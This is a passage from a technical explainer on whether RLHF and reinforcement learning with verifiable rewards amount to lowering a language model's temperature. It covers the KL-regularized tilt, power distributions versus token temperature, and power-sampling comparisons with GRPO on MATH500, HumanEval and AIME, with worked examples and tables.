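Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards often gives a correct answer a reward of 1 and an incorrect answer a reward of 0. The tilt then multiplies the weight of every correct answer by the same factor, exp(1/β), so it preserves the base model's odds among them. Dymetman shows that as β approaches 0, the target approaches the base model with its incorrect answers removed, which he calls the filtered model.

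In one of his examples, a base model gives three correct answers probabilities of 0.10, 0.22 and 0.18, and gives two incorrect answers 0.25 each. The filtered model gives the correct answers 0.20, 0.44 and 0.36. Lowering the base model's temperature would instead favour the two incorrect answers, because they are its most likely ones.

The β a developer needs depends on how good the base model already is. Dymetman calculates that making 90% of answers correct requires a β of about 0.23 if the base model is right 10% of the time and about 0.45 if it is right half the time. The same β can therefore change one model mildly and another drastically, so it is a poor measure of how much a training run has "cooled" the model.

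Preserving the odds among correct answers does not guarantee variety. If the base model favours one correct solution over another by 100 to 1, the tilted distribution does too. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) find in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that a weak penalty combined with equal rewards tends to produce a concentrated target, in which case even a perfect training algorithm would give a model with little variety. They rescale the rewards so that the target gives substantial probability to all the good answers, including those the base model rarely produces.

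### Tempering and tilting together

Real rewards may partly include the base model's log-likelihood. *Verbalized Sampling*, a paper on the causes of mode collapse, finds that annotators systematically favour familiar text. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) describes the same bias as a preference for answers to which base models assign high probability, even when alternatives are equally correct.

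Suppose the learned reward is a measure of true quality, q(y), plus a small multiple λ of the base model's log-likelihood, with the base model again serving as the reference. The optimum becomes

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1 + λ/β) · exp(q(y)/β)

A small β magnifies the bias along with the rest of the reward. If λ and β are both 0.1, the exponent on the base model is 2, the same as for a sequence temperature of 0.5. Tuning could thus unintentionally lower the temperature by a sizeable amount, in addition to reweighting answers by quality.

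Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, study this wider family of distributions, which they call "tempered and tilted". With β used as elsewhere in this derivation, its members have the form

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^α · exp(r(y)/β)

The exponent α is an inverse temperature that acts on the reference model alone, and β sets the strength of the reward. Setting α = 1 gives the ordinary tilt, and dropping the reward gives the power distribution. With α = 0 the reference model has no influence, and a negative α favours answers to which it assigns low probability.

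Sampling from a member of this family at temperature τ divides α by τ and multiplies β by τ. The β = 0.5 tilt in the table has α = 1, so sampling from it at τ = 2 gives α = 0.5 and β = 1. Undoing only the reward would require changing β while holding α fixed, but adjusting the finished model's temperature changes both.

Having both controls is useful because the reference model and the reward are both imperfect guides to the right answer. The three researchers set the two weights using a few questions with known answers. To sample without retraining, they then draw n candidates from the reference model and pick one at random, with probabilities that depend on each candidate's reward and likelihood. The divergence from the intended distribution shrinks in proportion to 1/n.

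Training can produce the same family of distributions. The KL penalty is the sum of a term that encourages variety and a term that discourages answers that are unlikely under the reference model. Ordinary RLHF weights both terms by β. Slocum and colleagues weight them separately, with a for variety and b for closeness to the reference, and the optimal policy is then proportional to π_ref(y)^(b/a) · exp(r(y)/a).

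### Where the formula stops applying

The tilt is the best possible solution to the training objective, but real training may not reach it. Fan points out that practical algorithms optimize approximations to the objective. Developers also stop training early. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) observes that an explicit KL penalty often gives much the same result as stopping training once the model has moved a set distance from its starting point. How far a tuned model moves may then depend more on when training stops than on β, and a model stopped early may not match the tilt for any value of β. Dymetman notes that some recent recipes for reasoning models drop the penalty altogether. With right-or-wrong rewards, every distribution over correct answers is then equally good, so the objective gives no reason to keep the base model's odds.

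Even with the penalty, a network may be unable to represent the target. Dymetman illustrates this with sequences of three symbols, each 0, 1 or 2, which count as correct if the first symbol equals the last. Nine of the 27 possible sequences are correct, as are about 35% of the base model's samples. He trained a model that chose each symbol based only on the previous one, so it could not compare the last symbol with the first.

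At β = 0.2, the restricted model put 97% of its probability on 000, 111 and 222, which it could produce by copying the previous symbol. At β = 0.1, it put 97% on 000 alone, and its entropy was 0.22 nats, compared with about 2.0 for the filtered model. The same architecture could have come much closer to the filtered model, but only by getting more answers wrong, which a small β penalizes heavily. A model without this restriction could represent the target, but it also collapsed when β was small enough because training took a poor path towards that target.

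This is a toy model, and Dymetman presents the mechanism as a qualitative prediction, not a guarantee. If the mechanism carries over to large models, some of the narrowing after tuning occurs because some correct answers are easier to learn than others, a factor that neither the temperature formula nor the tilt formula includes.

*Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (2025) describes a departure from the ideal tilt that looks more like cooling. It argues that, in practice, reinforcement learning mainly strengthens the correct answers that were already likely under the base model. It proves that likelier correct answers have a better chance of gaining probability, and that the gains are proportional to the base probability. Proportional gains alone would leave the odds among correct answers unchanged, as in the ideal tilt, so the distribution must narrow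 because some correct answers gain nothing. Training can therefore reinforce the base model's preferences even when the reward carries no information about them.

Instruction tuning on examples has no such closed form because it has no reward and no β. Fan describes it as fitting the model to the distribution q of the example answers by minimizing KL(q ‖ π). The base model does not appear in this expression. It matters only as the starting point for training, so what remains of its preferences depends on how long training lasts and how well the network generalizes from the examples.

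*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* finds that supervised fine-tuning has no built-in tendency towards collapse, and that it can raise or lower a model's diversity to bring it closer to that of the training data.

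## The view that tuning sharpens whole answers, which token temperature cannot copy

The formulas for RLHF and for self-rewarding training assign probabilities to whole answers, but the temperature setting in ordinary software acts on one token at a time. A third view is therefore possible, in which tuning cools the distribution over whole answers in a way that no token temperature can reproduce. If so, an experiment could find clear differences between a tuned model and a cooled base model even though tuning had added no outside information.

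Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, start from evidence that reinforcement learning mostly favours reasoning that is already likely under the base model. They argue that if a trained model is only a sharper version of its base, it should be possible to write down the sharper distribution and sample from it without training. They propose using the power distribution, which they say is commonly mistaken for the distribution that low-temperature sampling produces.

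### One normalization or many

The power distribution raises the probability of every complete answer to a power α and divides once by the total. Leaving the prompt out of the notation,

π_α(y) = p(y)^α / Z, where Z = Σ_y′ p(y′)^α

Its sequence temperature is 1/α, and it keeps the answers in their original order.

Sampling each token at T = 1/α uses the same exponent but divides at every step. The divisor at step t is the sum of the powered next-token probabilities:

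Z_t = Σ_v p(v | y₁, …, y_{t−1})^α

Multiplying the steps together gives the probability of a whole answer under token temperature:

r(y) = p(y)^α / (Z₁ · Z₂ · … · Zₙ)

The numerators of π_α and r are identical. *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026) proves that the two distributions agree only if the product of the divisors is the same for every possible answer. This is true when answers are a single token, or when next-token probabilities never depend on the earlier text, as in a string of independent random digits. In ordinary language these probabilities do depend on the earlier text, so the product varies from answer to answer.

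Compared with the power distribution, token temperature gives extra weight to answers that contain uncertain steps, because it divides by Z_t at each step. If one token has probability 1, Z_t is 1 and the division changes nothing. If four tokens are equally likely and α = 2, Z_t is 4 × (1/4)², or one quarter, and dividing by it multiplies the answer's weight by four.

### The next-token rule

A language model has to write from left to right, so it helps to know what the power distribution implies for a single token. Let s be the text so far, v a candidate for the next token and c a possible continuation after v. The probability of v is the total weight of all answers that begin with s and v, divided by the total weight of all answers that begin with s:

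π_α(v | s) = Σ_c p(s, v, c)^α / Σ_w Σ_c p(s, w, c)^α

By the chain rule, p(s, v, c) equals p(s) · p(v | s) · p(c | s, v). The factor p(s)^α appears in every term above and below the line, so it cancels. This leaves the rule that Ji, Tutunov and colleagues (2026) prove in *Scalable Power Sampling*:

π_α(v | s) ∝ p(v | s)^α · S(v), where S(v) = Σ_c p(c | s, v)^α

Token temperature keeps the first factor and drops S(v). The two rules are the same at the last token of an answer, where nothing follows and S(v) is therefore 1 for every candidate, but they can differ a great deal earlier in the answer.

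Karan and Du describe the same contrast as a difference in the order of two operations. Token temperature adds up the probabilities of all the answers a token could lead to, then raises the sum to the power α. The power distribution raises each answer's probability to the power α, then adds up the results. It therefore gives more weight than token temperature does to a token with a few very likely continuations, and less to one with many mediocre continuations.

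No software can compute S(v) exactly for long texts, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^470 continuations of 100 tokens. Practical methods estimate its effect by generating and scoring extra text, but *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test Time Sharpening LLMs* (2026) reports that existing samplers do not reproduce the power distribution accurately with a realistic amount of computation. *Power-SMC* (Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues, 2026) proves that sampling at T = 1/α is the best starting point for one such method among rules that use only the text so far. The method still has to correct the result by giving less weight to candidate answers that have gone through uncertain steps.

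### A two-token example

*Sharpen Without Search* (Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the gap with a model that writes two-token answers using only the tokens *a* and *b*. The first token is *a* with probability 0.6. After *a*, the second token is *a* with probability 0.9. After *b*, the two tokens are equally likely. The table compares the base model with both kinds of sharpening at α = 2.

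| | aa | ab | ba | bb | All answers starting with b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.540 | 0.060 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.400 |
| Token temperature 0.5 | 0.684 | 0.008 | 0.154 | 0.154 | 0.308 |
| Power distribution, α = 2 | 0.777 | 0.010 | 0.107 | 0.107 | 0.213 |

Token temperature gives a and b weights of 0.6² = 0.36 and 0.4² = 0.16, so b gets 0.16/0.52 = 0.308. The power distribution also multiplies each weight by S, the sum of the squared probabilities of the continuations. S is 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82 after a and 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5 after b. The weights become 0.36 × 0.82 = 0.295 and 0.16 × 0.5 = 0.080, so b gets 0.213.

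At α = 2, S(v) is the probability that two continuations sampled independently after v are identical. This probability is 82% after a and 50% after b, so the power distribution makes b less likely than token temperature does.

### Reading the sum as an entropy

For other values of α, S(v) still measures how predictable the continuation is. The Rényi entropy of order α, a relative of ordinary entropy, is defined for a distribution q as

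H_α(q) = log(Σ_c q(c)^α) / (1 − α)

It is zero when one outcome is certain and log N when N outcomes are equally likely. If q_v is the distribution of continuations after v, rearranging the definition gives

S(v) = exp(−(α − 1) · H_α(q_v))

For α above 1 the exponent is negative, so a token loses weight when its continuations are uncertain. Tomihari and Sato (2026), in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation*, express the difference between the two rules as a ratio of odds. For any two candidate tokens v and w,

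(odds of v against w under the power distribution) / (odds under token temperature) = exp((α − 1) · [H_α(q_w) − H_α(q_v)])

In the example, the entropies at α = 2 are 0.198 after a and 0.693 after b. They differ by 0.495, and the exponential of that is 1.64. Token temperature gives odds of 2.25 to 1 in favour of a, and multiplying by 1.64 gives the power distribution's 3.69 to 1. This correction depends on everything that might follow each token, so Tomihari and Sato conclude that no low-compute rule based on next-token probabilities alone can supply it.

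This preference for predictable continuations could help with reasoning. Karan and Du connect it to "pivotal tokens", single choices that largely determine whether a solution succeeds. A wrong step may have a high probability because it allows many continuations, even if each is unlikely. Lowering the token temperature can make such a step more likely still, whereas the power distribution favours a step that leads to one highly probable solution.

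The same preference could be harmful on an open-ended request. With α = 4, a story opening with 100 equally likely continuations has an S of 100 × (1/100)⁴, or one in a million, while an opening with only one continuation has an S of 1. The power distribution would then give the second, more predictable opening a higher probability, even if the base model produced the first one nine times as often. Whole-answer sharpening would therefore push stories towards stock plots more strongly than token temperature does.

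The correction can be largest at the start of an answer, where the most text remains to be written. *LLM Probability Concentration* finds that tuning narrows the distribution over early tokens most, which fits this view. This is weak evidence, though, because training on examples with a standard opening would have the same effect.

### How far apart the two distributions can be

A small change to the two-token example makes the gap much larger. Suppose opening A has probability 0.51 and leads to a thousand equally likely endings, while opening B has probability 0.49 and leads to just one. At T = 0.5, about 52% of samples start with A. Under the power distribution with α = 2, only about 0.1% do, because each answer that starts with A has a probability of just 0.00051. At T = 0.01, about 98% of samples start with A, but the power distribution with α = 100 puts almost all its probability on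 B. Another paper titled *Reasoning with Sampling* (2026), subtitled "Cutting at Decision Points", proves that the two distributions can be almost disjoint even for two-token answers.

Lowering the token temperature can also increase variety here. As T falls from 1 to 0.01, the entropy of the whole answer rises from 4.2 to 6.9 nats, because more samples go through A and its thousand endings remain equally likely. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, show the same effect in a milder model, where the slightly more likely first token leads to an uncertain second token. They prove that lowering the sequence temperature never increases entropy, a guarantee that token temperature lacks. They leave open how often lowering the token temperature increases entropy in real language models, but Caccia and colleagues found that it usually makes the output less varied.

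Token temperature can change the ranking of whole answers too. In an example from Karan and Du, the answers ab, ba and bb have probabilities 0.40, 0.25 and 0.25. (These add up to 0.9, but rescaling them does not affect the comparison.) After rescaling, ab is the most likely answer at 44%, but b is the more likely first token. At T = 0.25, ab falls to 29%, while ba and bb rise to 35% each. The power distribution with α = 4 instead raises ab to 77%. As T approaches 0, the probability of ab under token-by-token sampling also approaches 0. *Long Horizon Temperature Scaling* (2023) makes the general point that lowering token temperature to zero may not find the most likely answer.

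A tuned model may therefore rank whole answers differently from a base model sampled at a lower token temperature, even if tuning preserved the base model's ranking exactly. In that case, lowering the token temperature changed the ranking.

### What whole-answer sharpening would look like in a tuned model

Suppose training turned the base model in the table into its power distribution with α = 2. The trained model starts with b 21.3% of the time. Sampling its tokens at T = 2 raises this to 34.2%, still short of the base model's 40%. The same setting would have recovered the base model fully if training had worked like a lower token temperature. Here, only a sequence temperature of 2 would do so. If raising the token temperature of a tuned model fails to recover its base model, that is therefore evidence that tuning did not simply lower the token temperature, but it does not rule out that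 tuning only sharpened the distribution over whole answers.

The straight-line test from the discussion of rewards separates these possibilities better when applied to whole answers. If tuning sharpens whole answers, they all fall on one line, but the same plot for individual tokens shows scatter because S(v) varies between tokens.

Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues ran something close to a token-level version of this test. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model towards the power distribution of a larger model, with α = 4, then fitted a line predicting the trained model's token log-probabilities from those of its starting point. A slope of 1 means no sharpening, and lowering only the temperature would give a slope of 1/T everywhere. The median slope was 2.02 on text written by the trained model and 1.21 on text written by the starting model. Ordinary distillation, which trained the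 small model to match the larger model's next-token probabilities at T = 1/α, gave a slope of 1.14, nearly the same on both kinds of text.

No single token temperature describes the first model, but this does not prove that it learned the power distribution. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues trained it only on its own answers, where they expected the sharpening to be strongest. Their method used no human preferences or correctness labels, so we cannot infer from the slopes how ordinary alignment tuning behaves.

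Ordinary tuning could nevertheless include some whole-answer sharpening, because raters tend to favour familiar text. Such sharpening improves answers only if likelier answers tend to be better, a condition that Tomihari and Sato state for any reward r. As α increases, the average of r changes at a rate equal to the covariance of r with the log-likelihood:

d/dα E[r(y)] = Cov(r(y), log p(y))

Both the average and the covariance are taken over answers drawn from the power distribution at the current α. In the earlier example with four answers, the covariance under the base model is about −0.18, which is why cooling lowered the average reward. Only experiments can show whether more likely answers tend to be better in real models.

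### A sequence temperature inside the training objective

Training can also apply a sequence temperature to a model that has already learned from a reward. The separate weights that Slocum and colleagues give to the two parts of the KL penalty have this effect. Written out, the penalty is a cross-entropy minus an entropy:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = H(π, π_ref) − H(π)

The cross-entropy H(π, π_ref) is the average of −log π_ref(y) over the trained model's answers. With weight a on entropy and b on cross-entropy, the quantity to maximize is

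E[r(y)] + a · H(π) − b · H(π, π_ref)

Taking the exponent b/a outside both factors of the optimum, π_ref(y)^(b/a) · exp(r(y)/a), gives

π(y) ∝ [π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/b)]^(b/a)

The expression in brackets is the unnormalized ordinary RLHF optimum with β = b. The new objective therefore produces the ordinary tuned model at a sequence temperature of a/b. Slocum and colleagues write this temperature as α/β, where α is the weight on entropy, not the exponent of the power distribution.

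For example, the last column of the earlier four-answer table gives the tilt with β = 0.5 at a sequence temperature of 2, which is the target of training with b = 0.5 and a = 1. If a is smaller than b, the objective cools the tuned model instead.

The identity relates two tuned models at different temperatures, but it does not make a tuned model equivalent to a base model sampled at a lower temperature. It can be used to build a whole-answer temperature into a model's weights, so that ordinary sampling from the new model can approximate a distribution that token temperature cannot produce.

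### Keeping the order does not protect quality

Slocum and colleagues see an important advantage in sequence temperature because it preserves the order of answers. They write that the best or most widely preferred answers always remain the most likely. This is true of an individual answer if the tuned model ranks it first to begin with. But the quality of a sample depends on the total probability of good answers, and raising the temperature can drastically reduce that total without changing the order.

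Suppose a tuned model gives one good answer a probability of 0.99 and another acceptable answer 0.009. It spreads the remaining 0.001 evenly over a million junk answers, at 10⁻⁹ each. A sequence temperature of 2 replaces every probability with its square root. The good answer's weight is then 0.995 and the acceptable answer's is 0.095. Each junk answer has a weight of only 0.0000316, but a million of them add up to 31.6.

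| Sequence temperature | Good answer | Acceptable answer | All junk answers together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 0.9% | 0.1% |
| 1.2 | 95% | 1.9% | 3% |
| 1.5 | 49% | 2.1% | 49% |
| 2 | 3% | 0.3% | 97% |

At a sequence temperature of 2, the good answer is still about 31,000 times as likely as any particular junk answer, but 97% of samples are junk. This is a hypothetical calculation about the exact distribution. It does not come from Slocum and colleagues or describe the models they trained.

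Sequence heating can be worse than token heating. Above a temperature of 1, the exponent α is below 1, which reverses the sign in the formula for S(v), so tokens with uncertain continuations gain weight. Suppose all the junk answers in the example begin with the same odd token, which has a probability of 0.001 and leads to a million equally likely endings. Token sampling at T = 2 gives that token a probability of only about 3%, because the number of endings doesn't affect the first step. Sequence sampling at the same temperature gives it 97%, because the weights of all the endings are added together.

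When the temperature is raised token by token, small risks accumulate over a long answer. If each of 100 steps had a 3% risk of an odd token, about 95% of answers would contain at least one. But raising the temperature exactly over whole answers would not be safer if an odd token leaves the model less certain about what follows, because it gives extra weight to answers that contain such tokens.

Slocum and colleagues acknowledge that quality falls at high sequence temperatures, and suggest that noise in the preference data may be one reason. But they report that their trained models did not produce mostly nonsense even at very high settings. Preserving the order of answers cannot explain this result on its own. One possible explanation is that their DPO-style training compares only pairs of answers in a dataset. It shifts probability between those answers without directly raising the probability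 of the countless junk answers outside the dataset, so the trained model may remain far from the distribution that an exact high sequence temperature would give.

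## Whether sharpening without a reward matches reward training on reasoning problems

Researchers can compare sharpening and reward training directly on mathematics and programming problems, because software can check a final answer against a known result or run code against tests. They can use these checks to score both a model trained with this kind of check as its reward and a base model whose output they only sharpened. If the two scores match, the reward probably added little that the base model's probabilities lacked. The comparison slightly favours reward training, which optimizes for the same kind of check used in the evaluation.

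The usual training method in these comparisons is GRPO (group relative policy optimization). For each problem it samples a group of answers, marks each one right or wrong, and raises the probability of answers that score above the group's average.

### What repeated attempts reveal

Researchers call accuracy on a single sampled answer pass@1. More generally, pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If a model solves a given problem with probability c, its chance of success in k independent attempts is

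pass@k = 1 − (1 − c)^k

Pass@1 measures how often a single answer is correct. Pass@k measures how often at least one of k answers is correct, so at large k variety helps as long as some of the answers are correct.

One model can score higher on pass@1 while another scores higher on pass@100. Suppose a base model solves one problem 30% of the time and another 2% of the time, and training changes these rates to 90% and 0.1%. Averaged over the two problems, pass@1 rises from 16% to 45%, but pass@100 falls from 93% to 55%.

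*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares base and trained models across several model families, sizes and training algorithms. Models trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards often solved more problems when given few attempts at each, but the base model could overtake the trained one when both had many attempts. On some problems, the base model still produced correct reasoning that the trained model no longer did. Yue and colleagues conclude that training mostly concentrates probability on reasoning the base model already had.

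This fits sharpening better than it fits an ideal tilt. With a right-or-wrong reward, the tilt makes a correct answer more likely on every problem the base model has any chance of solving. With β = 0.5, for example, a 2% success rate becomes 13%. Pass@k should then improve at every k, at least on the training problems. Lowering the temperature makes a correct answer rarer wherever the base model gives wrong answers a higher probability, and those problems determine pass@k when k is large.

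However, real training can fall short of the tilt because, as *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out, the model learns only from the answers it samples. If none of them is correct, there is nothing to reinforce. At a 2% success rate, a group of eight samples contains no correct answer 85% of the time. The paper argues that a curriculum, a planned order of training problems, can enable a model to solve problems its base model can't. Tomihari and Sato also cite work by Liu and colleagues in which prolonged reinforcement learning beat the base model even under broad pass@k tests. The crossing at large k may therefore result from common training recipes rather than a limit on what training with a reward can achieve.

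Pass@k at large k also counts lucky guesses as solutions. On a multiple-choice test with four options, random guessing gives a pass@16 of 99%, so a high pass@k there is weak evidence of reasoning.

### A sampler for sharpened answers

Karan and Du asked whether sampling alone could make a base model perform as well as one trained with GRPO. They approximated the power distribution with α = 4, which is a sequence temperature of 0.25, using Markov chain Monte Carlo methods. These methods start from a draft and repeatedly accept or reject random changes to it.

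The sampler builds an answer in blocks of 192 tokens, up to a limit of 16 blocks. It writes each new block by ordinary sampling at T = 0.25. It then picks a random position anywhere in the text so far, rewrites everything from there to the end of the block, and decides whether to keep the new version. After ten such attempts it moves on to the next block. If x is the current text, x′ the proposed text and q the probability of proposing one from the other, the chance of keeping x′ is

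A = min(1, [p(x′)^α · q(x | x′)] / [p(x)^α · q(x′ | x)])

The q terms correct for the fact that the rewriting procedure already favours some texts. Because the proposals use T = 1/α, most of this expression cancels. Each q contains the same powered probabilities as the target, divided by the normalizers Z_t of token temperature, so only those normalizers remain:

A = min(1, ∏ Z_t(x′) / ∏ Z_t(x))

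Both products run over the rewritten positions. The normalizers are larger at predictable steps, so the sampler tends to keep rewrites that contain more of these steps.

In the earlier two-token example with α = 2, the second-step normalizer is 0.82 after *a* and 0.5 after *b*, so the sampler always accepts a change from *ba* to *aa* but accepts the reverse change only 61% of the time. Over many steps, this correction lowers the share of answers starting with *b* from 30.8% under token temperature to 21.3% under the power distribution.

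The procedure uses neither correct answers nor a grader, but it generates about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling for answers of average length in the mathematics test.

### How much of the gain sampling recovers

Karan and Du compared four methods on three tests. MATH500 has 500 competition problems, HumanEval has 164 programming tasks with unit tests, and GPQA Diamond has 198 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in science. GRPO training used only mathematics problems. The table gives pass@1 in percent.

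| Model | Test | Plain sampling | Token temperature 0.25 | Power sampling | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH500 | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 78.5 |
| | HumanEval | 32.9 | 51.2 | 57.3 | 53.7 |
| | GPQA | 27.8 | 35.3 | 38.9 | 39.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MATH500 | 49.8 | 62.8 | 70.6 | 74.0 |
| | HumanEval | 32.9 | 52.4 | 62.2 | 56.1 |
| | GPQA | 27.8 | 30.3 | 31.8 | 35.4 |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | MATH500 | 40.0 | 47.8 | 50.8 | 40.6 |
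| | HumanEval | 21.3 | 58.5 | 73.2 | 13.4 |
| | GPQA | 27.3 | 29.3 | 36.4 | 35.9 |

On MATH500, power sampling recovered about 86% of GRPO's gain over plain sampling for both Qwen models. Lowering the token temperature, which requires no extra computation, recovered 67% of the gain for the mathematics model and 54% for the general one. Lowering the temperature therefore reproduces much of the apparent effect of reward training on these models.

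Tomihari and Sato reran the sampler on Qwen2.5-Math-7B and got 50.8% for plain sampling, 68.3% for token temperature and 71.4% for power sampling. The methods ranked in the same order as before, but power sampling's lead over token temperature shrank to about three points.

The wins over GRPO outside mathematics are less informative. The GRPO models received no reward for code, so their HumanEval scores measure how well mathematics training transfers. The largest margin is on Phi, where GRPO hardly improved mathematics and made programming worse. Phi was also already an instruct model before this training. The two Qwen models have identical plain-sampling scores on both HumanEval and GPQA, which would be an odd coincidence for different models and is a reason to treat those baselines with caution.

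The pattern also weakens outside the Qwen family. *Adaptive Power Sampling for LLM Reasoning* extends the comparison to DeepSeek-Math-7B, which scored 36.2% on MATH500 with plain sampling, 36.6% at low token temperature and 42.4% with power sampling. DeepSeek's reinforcement-learning version scored 49.2%. Sharpening whole answers recovered roughly half of that gain, while lowering the token temperature recovered almost none. Tomihari and Sato acknowledge that they cannot fully rule out that benchmark problems were in their models' pretraining data. A memorized solution would be both likely and correct, which would make sharpening look more effective than it is on new problems.

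If GRPO amounted to sharpening, its answers should already be likely under the base model. Karan and Du found that GRPO's answers clustered at the very top of the range of average log-likelihood per token under the base model, with power-sampled answers close behind and more spread out. Sharpening would produce this pattern, but a tilt towards correct answers would produce a similar one wherever correct answers are also the likely ones.

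The two methods differed when the models had several attempts. On MATH500, GRPO's pass@k levelled off as k grew, while power sampling scored higher than GRPO for every k above 1 and matched the base model at the largest k. Power sampling in Karan and Du's experiment therefore did not reproduce the distribution that GRPO learned, even though the pass@1 scores were close. *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers* (2026) notes that researchers have judged power samplers mainly on pass@1 and pass@k. Methods that choose from or vote among many answers can do worse if the answers vary too little or share the same mistake.

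The best amount of sharpening also differs from problem to problem, so no single temperature, even a sequence temperature, gives the base model's best accuracy on every problem. *Adaptive Power Sampling* tried exponents (α) of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 on 20 MATH500 problems. One problem reached perfect accuracy at α = 2, another did best only at α = 16, and several peaked in between. Choosing the best exponent for each problem would have given an average accuracy 17 percentage points higher than using α = 4 throughout, and 13 points higher than using α = 2, the best single exponent.

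Sharpening a model that has already had reward training seems to help little. DeepSeek's trained model fell from 49.2% to 41.2% on MATH500 at a token temperature of 0.25, and it scored 49.4% with power sampling. The training may already have done most of the useful sharpening, which would explain the negligible gain from power sampling but not the eight-point drop at low temperature.

### Training for likelihood and for correctness

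Comparing a sampler with a trained model changes both the signal and the method. Some experiments suggest that the signal hardly matters. Shao and colleagues, whose GRPO setup Karan and Du used, improved mathematical reasoning with rewards that had little or even negative correlation with correctness. If such rewards can help, training may be increasing the probability of responses that the model was already likely to produce.

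*Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie, 2026) tested this by keeping the training method fixed and changing the reward. One version rewarded correct final answers, and the other rewarded the log-likelihood of the whole answer under the starting model. With no penalty for departing from the starting model, perfect likelihood training would make the model produce the starting model's single most likely answer every time.

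They trained two 3-billion-parameter instruct models on competition problems for 500 steps and a newer 4-billion-parameter instruct model on harder problems for 1,000 steps. The table shows pass@1 in percent. AIME is a difficult mathematics competition. Beam search decodes by extending several high-probability partial answers in parallel, in this case four.

| | Qwen2.5-3B, MATH500 | Llama-3.2-3B, MATH500 | Qwen3-4B, AIME 2024 |
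|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 58.3 | 38.2 | 29.5 |
| Power sampling, α = 4 | 65.8 | 46.3 | 27.6 |
| Beam search | 69.2 | 44.8 | 30.0 |
| Likelihood training, stopped early | 63.5 | 40.9 | 35.4 |
| Likelihood training, final model | 19.6 | 1.9 | 12.0 |
| Task-reward training, final model | 66.9 | 51.5 | 40.9 |

On MATH500, sharpening during sampling came close to reward training for the Qwen model, and beam search beat it. Likelihood training helped at first and then ruined both models, so it could give respectable results only if someone stopped it in time. If a developer uses accuracy on held-out problems to decide when to stop, the method still relies on some information about correctness.

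Reward training did better on the harder problems. It raised Qwen3-4B from 27.6% to 32.2% on AIME 2025 and from 9.4% to 16.6% on HMMT, another competition. It also improved pass@16 on all three hard tests (from 45.6% to 66.7% on AIME 2024), so the gains did not reduce variety at that k. Sixteen attempts are too few to test Yue and colleagues' claim about large k. On MATH500, reward training barely changed pass@16 for either of the smaller models, while power sampling lowered it by two to four points, unlike in Karan and Du's experiment.

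Power sampling scored below plain sampling on all three hard tests, but this result is hard to interpret because something in the implementation lowered accuracy. At α = 1 the power distribution is the model's ordinary distribution, so the sampler should match plain sampling. At that setting, Mittal and colleagues' version scored 22.4% on AIME 2024, against 29.5% for plain sampling, and 47.7% against 58.3% on MATH500 with the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. The sampler scored higher at α = 4 than at α = 1 on every test.

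Results from a true base model also suggest that power sampling struggles on hard problems. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) applied Karan and Du's method to Qwen3-4B-Base. On 90 AIME problems from 2022 to 2024, the method scored 10.0%, the same as sampling at T = 0.6 and slightly below the 11.1% from always choosing the most likely token. On the 30 problems from 2025, it scored 13.8%, compared with 9.6% for sampling at T = 0.6 and 13.3% for always choosing the most likely token. The share of responses without a final answer rose from 12.2% to 22.4%, and the share ending in repetition nearly doubled, to 13.1%.

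Mild sharpening fared better in Mittal and colleagues' experiments. Training Qwen3-4B towards its power distribution with α = 1.25, without a task reward, raised its score to 35.2% on AIME 2024 and 15.3% on HMMT. These gains were about half and four-fifths as large, respectively, as those from training with a task reward. Its AIME 2025 score barely improved. These tests are small (AIME has 30 problems a year), so differences of a few points are uncertain. Adding the same mild sharpening to a task reward made little difference.

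All three models had already gone through alignment tuning, so the experiment shows that a task reward can add something that sharpening a tuned model does not. It does not show whether the original tuning was itself a form of sharpening.

### Why likelihood favours short answers

Mittal and colleagues attribute the collapse of likelihood training to answer length. Each token multiplies an answer's probability by at most 1, so a longer answer usually has a lower total probability, even when each step is sensible.

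Suppose a 600-token solution has an average log-probability of −0.08 per token, close to what Tomihari and Sato measured for power-sampled solutions. Its total log-probability is −48. A ten-token answer with no working might average −2 per token, but its total is only −20, so it is more than a trillion times as likely as that particular solution. Ordinary sampling still rarely produces the short answer, because there are so many possible long solutions that their combined probability is much higher. Raising each probability to a power, or searching for the single most likely answer, removes the advantage that long solutions get from being so numerous.

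The training records fit this account. The likelihood reward kept rising while the answers got shorter and accuracy first rose and then fell, so the problem was the reward, not the optimizer. Mittal and colleagues also made the models generate text of a fixed length during training and scored all of it, so stopping early had no benefit. The final Qwen model then scored 60.0% on MATH500 instead of 19.6%, and the Llama model scored 44.5% instead of 1.9%.

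With length removed as a factor, likelihood training beat plain sampling but stayed about six points behind training on the task reward for both models (65.8% and 50.6% under the same fixed-length rule). That gap is a more useful estimate of what the correctness signal added than the collapse is, though it comes from two small models on one test.

Exact whole-answer sharpening tends to shorten answers, but reward training with GRPO slightly lengthened them in Karan and Du's experiment, from an average of 600 tokens to 671. Their sharpening sampler also produced longer answers, of about 679 tokens, which is surprising if it was sampling accurately from a distribution that favours short ones.

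### What the power samplers do in practice

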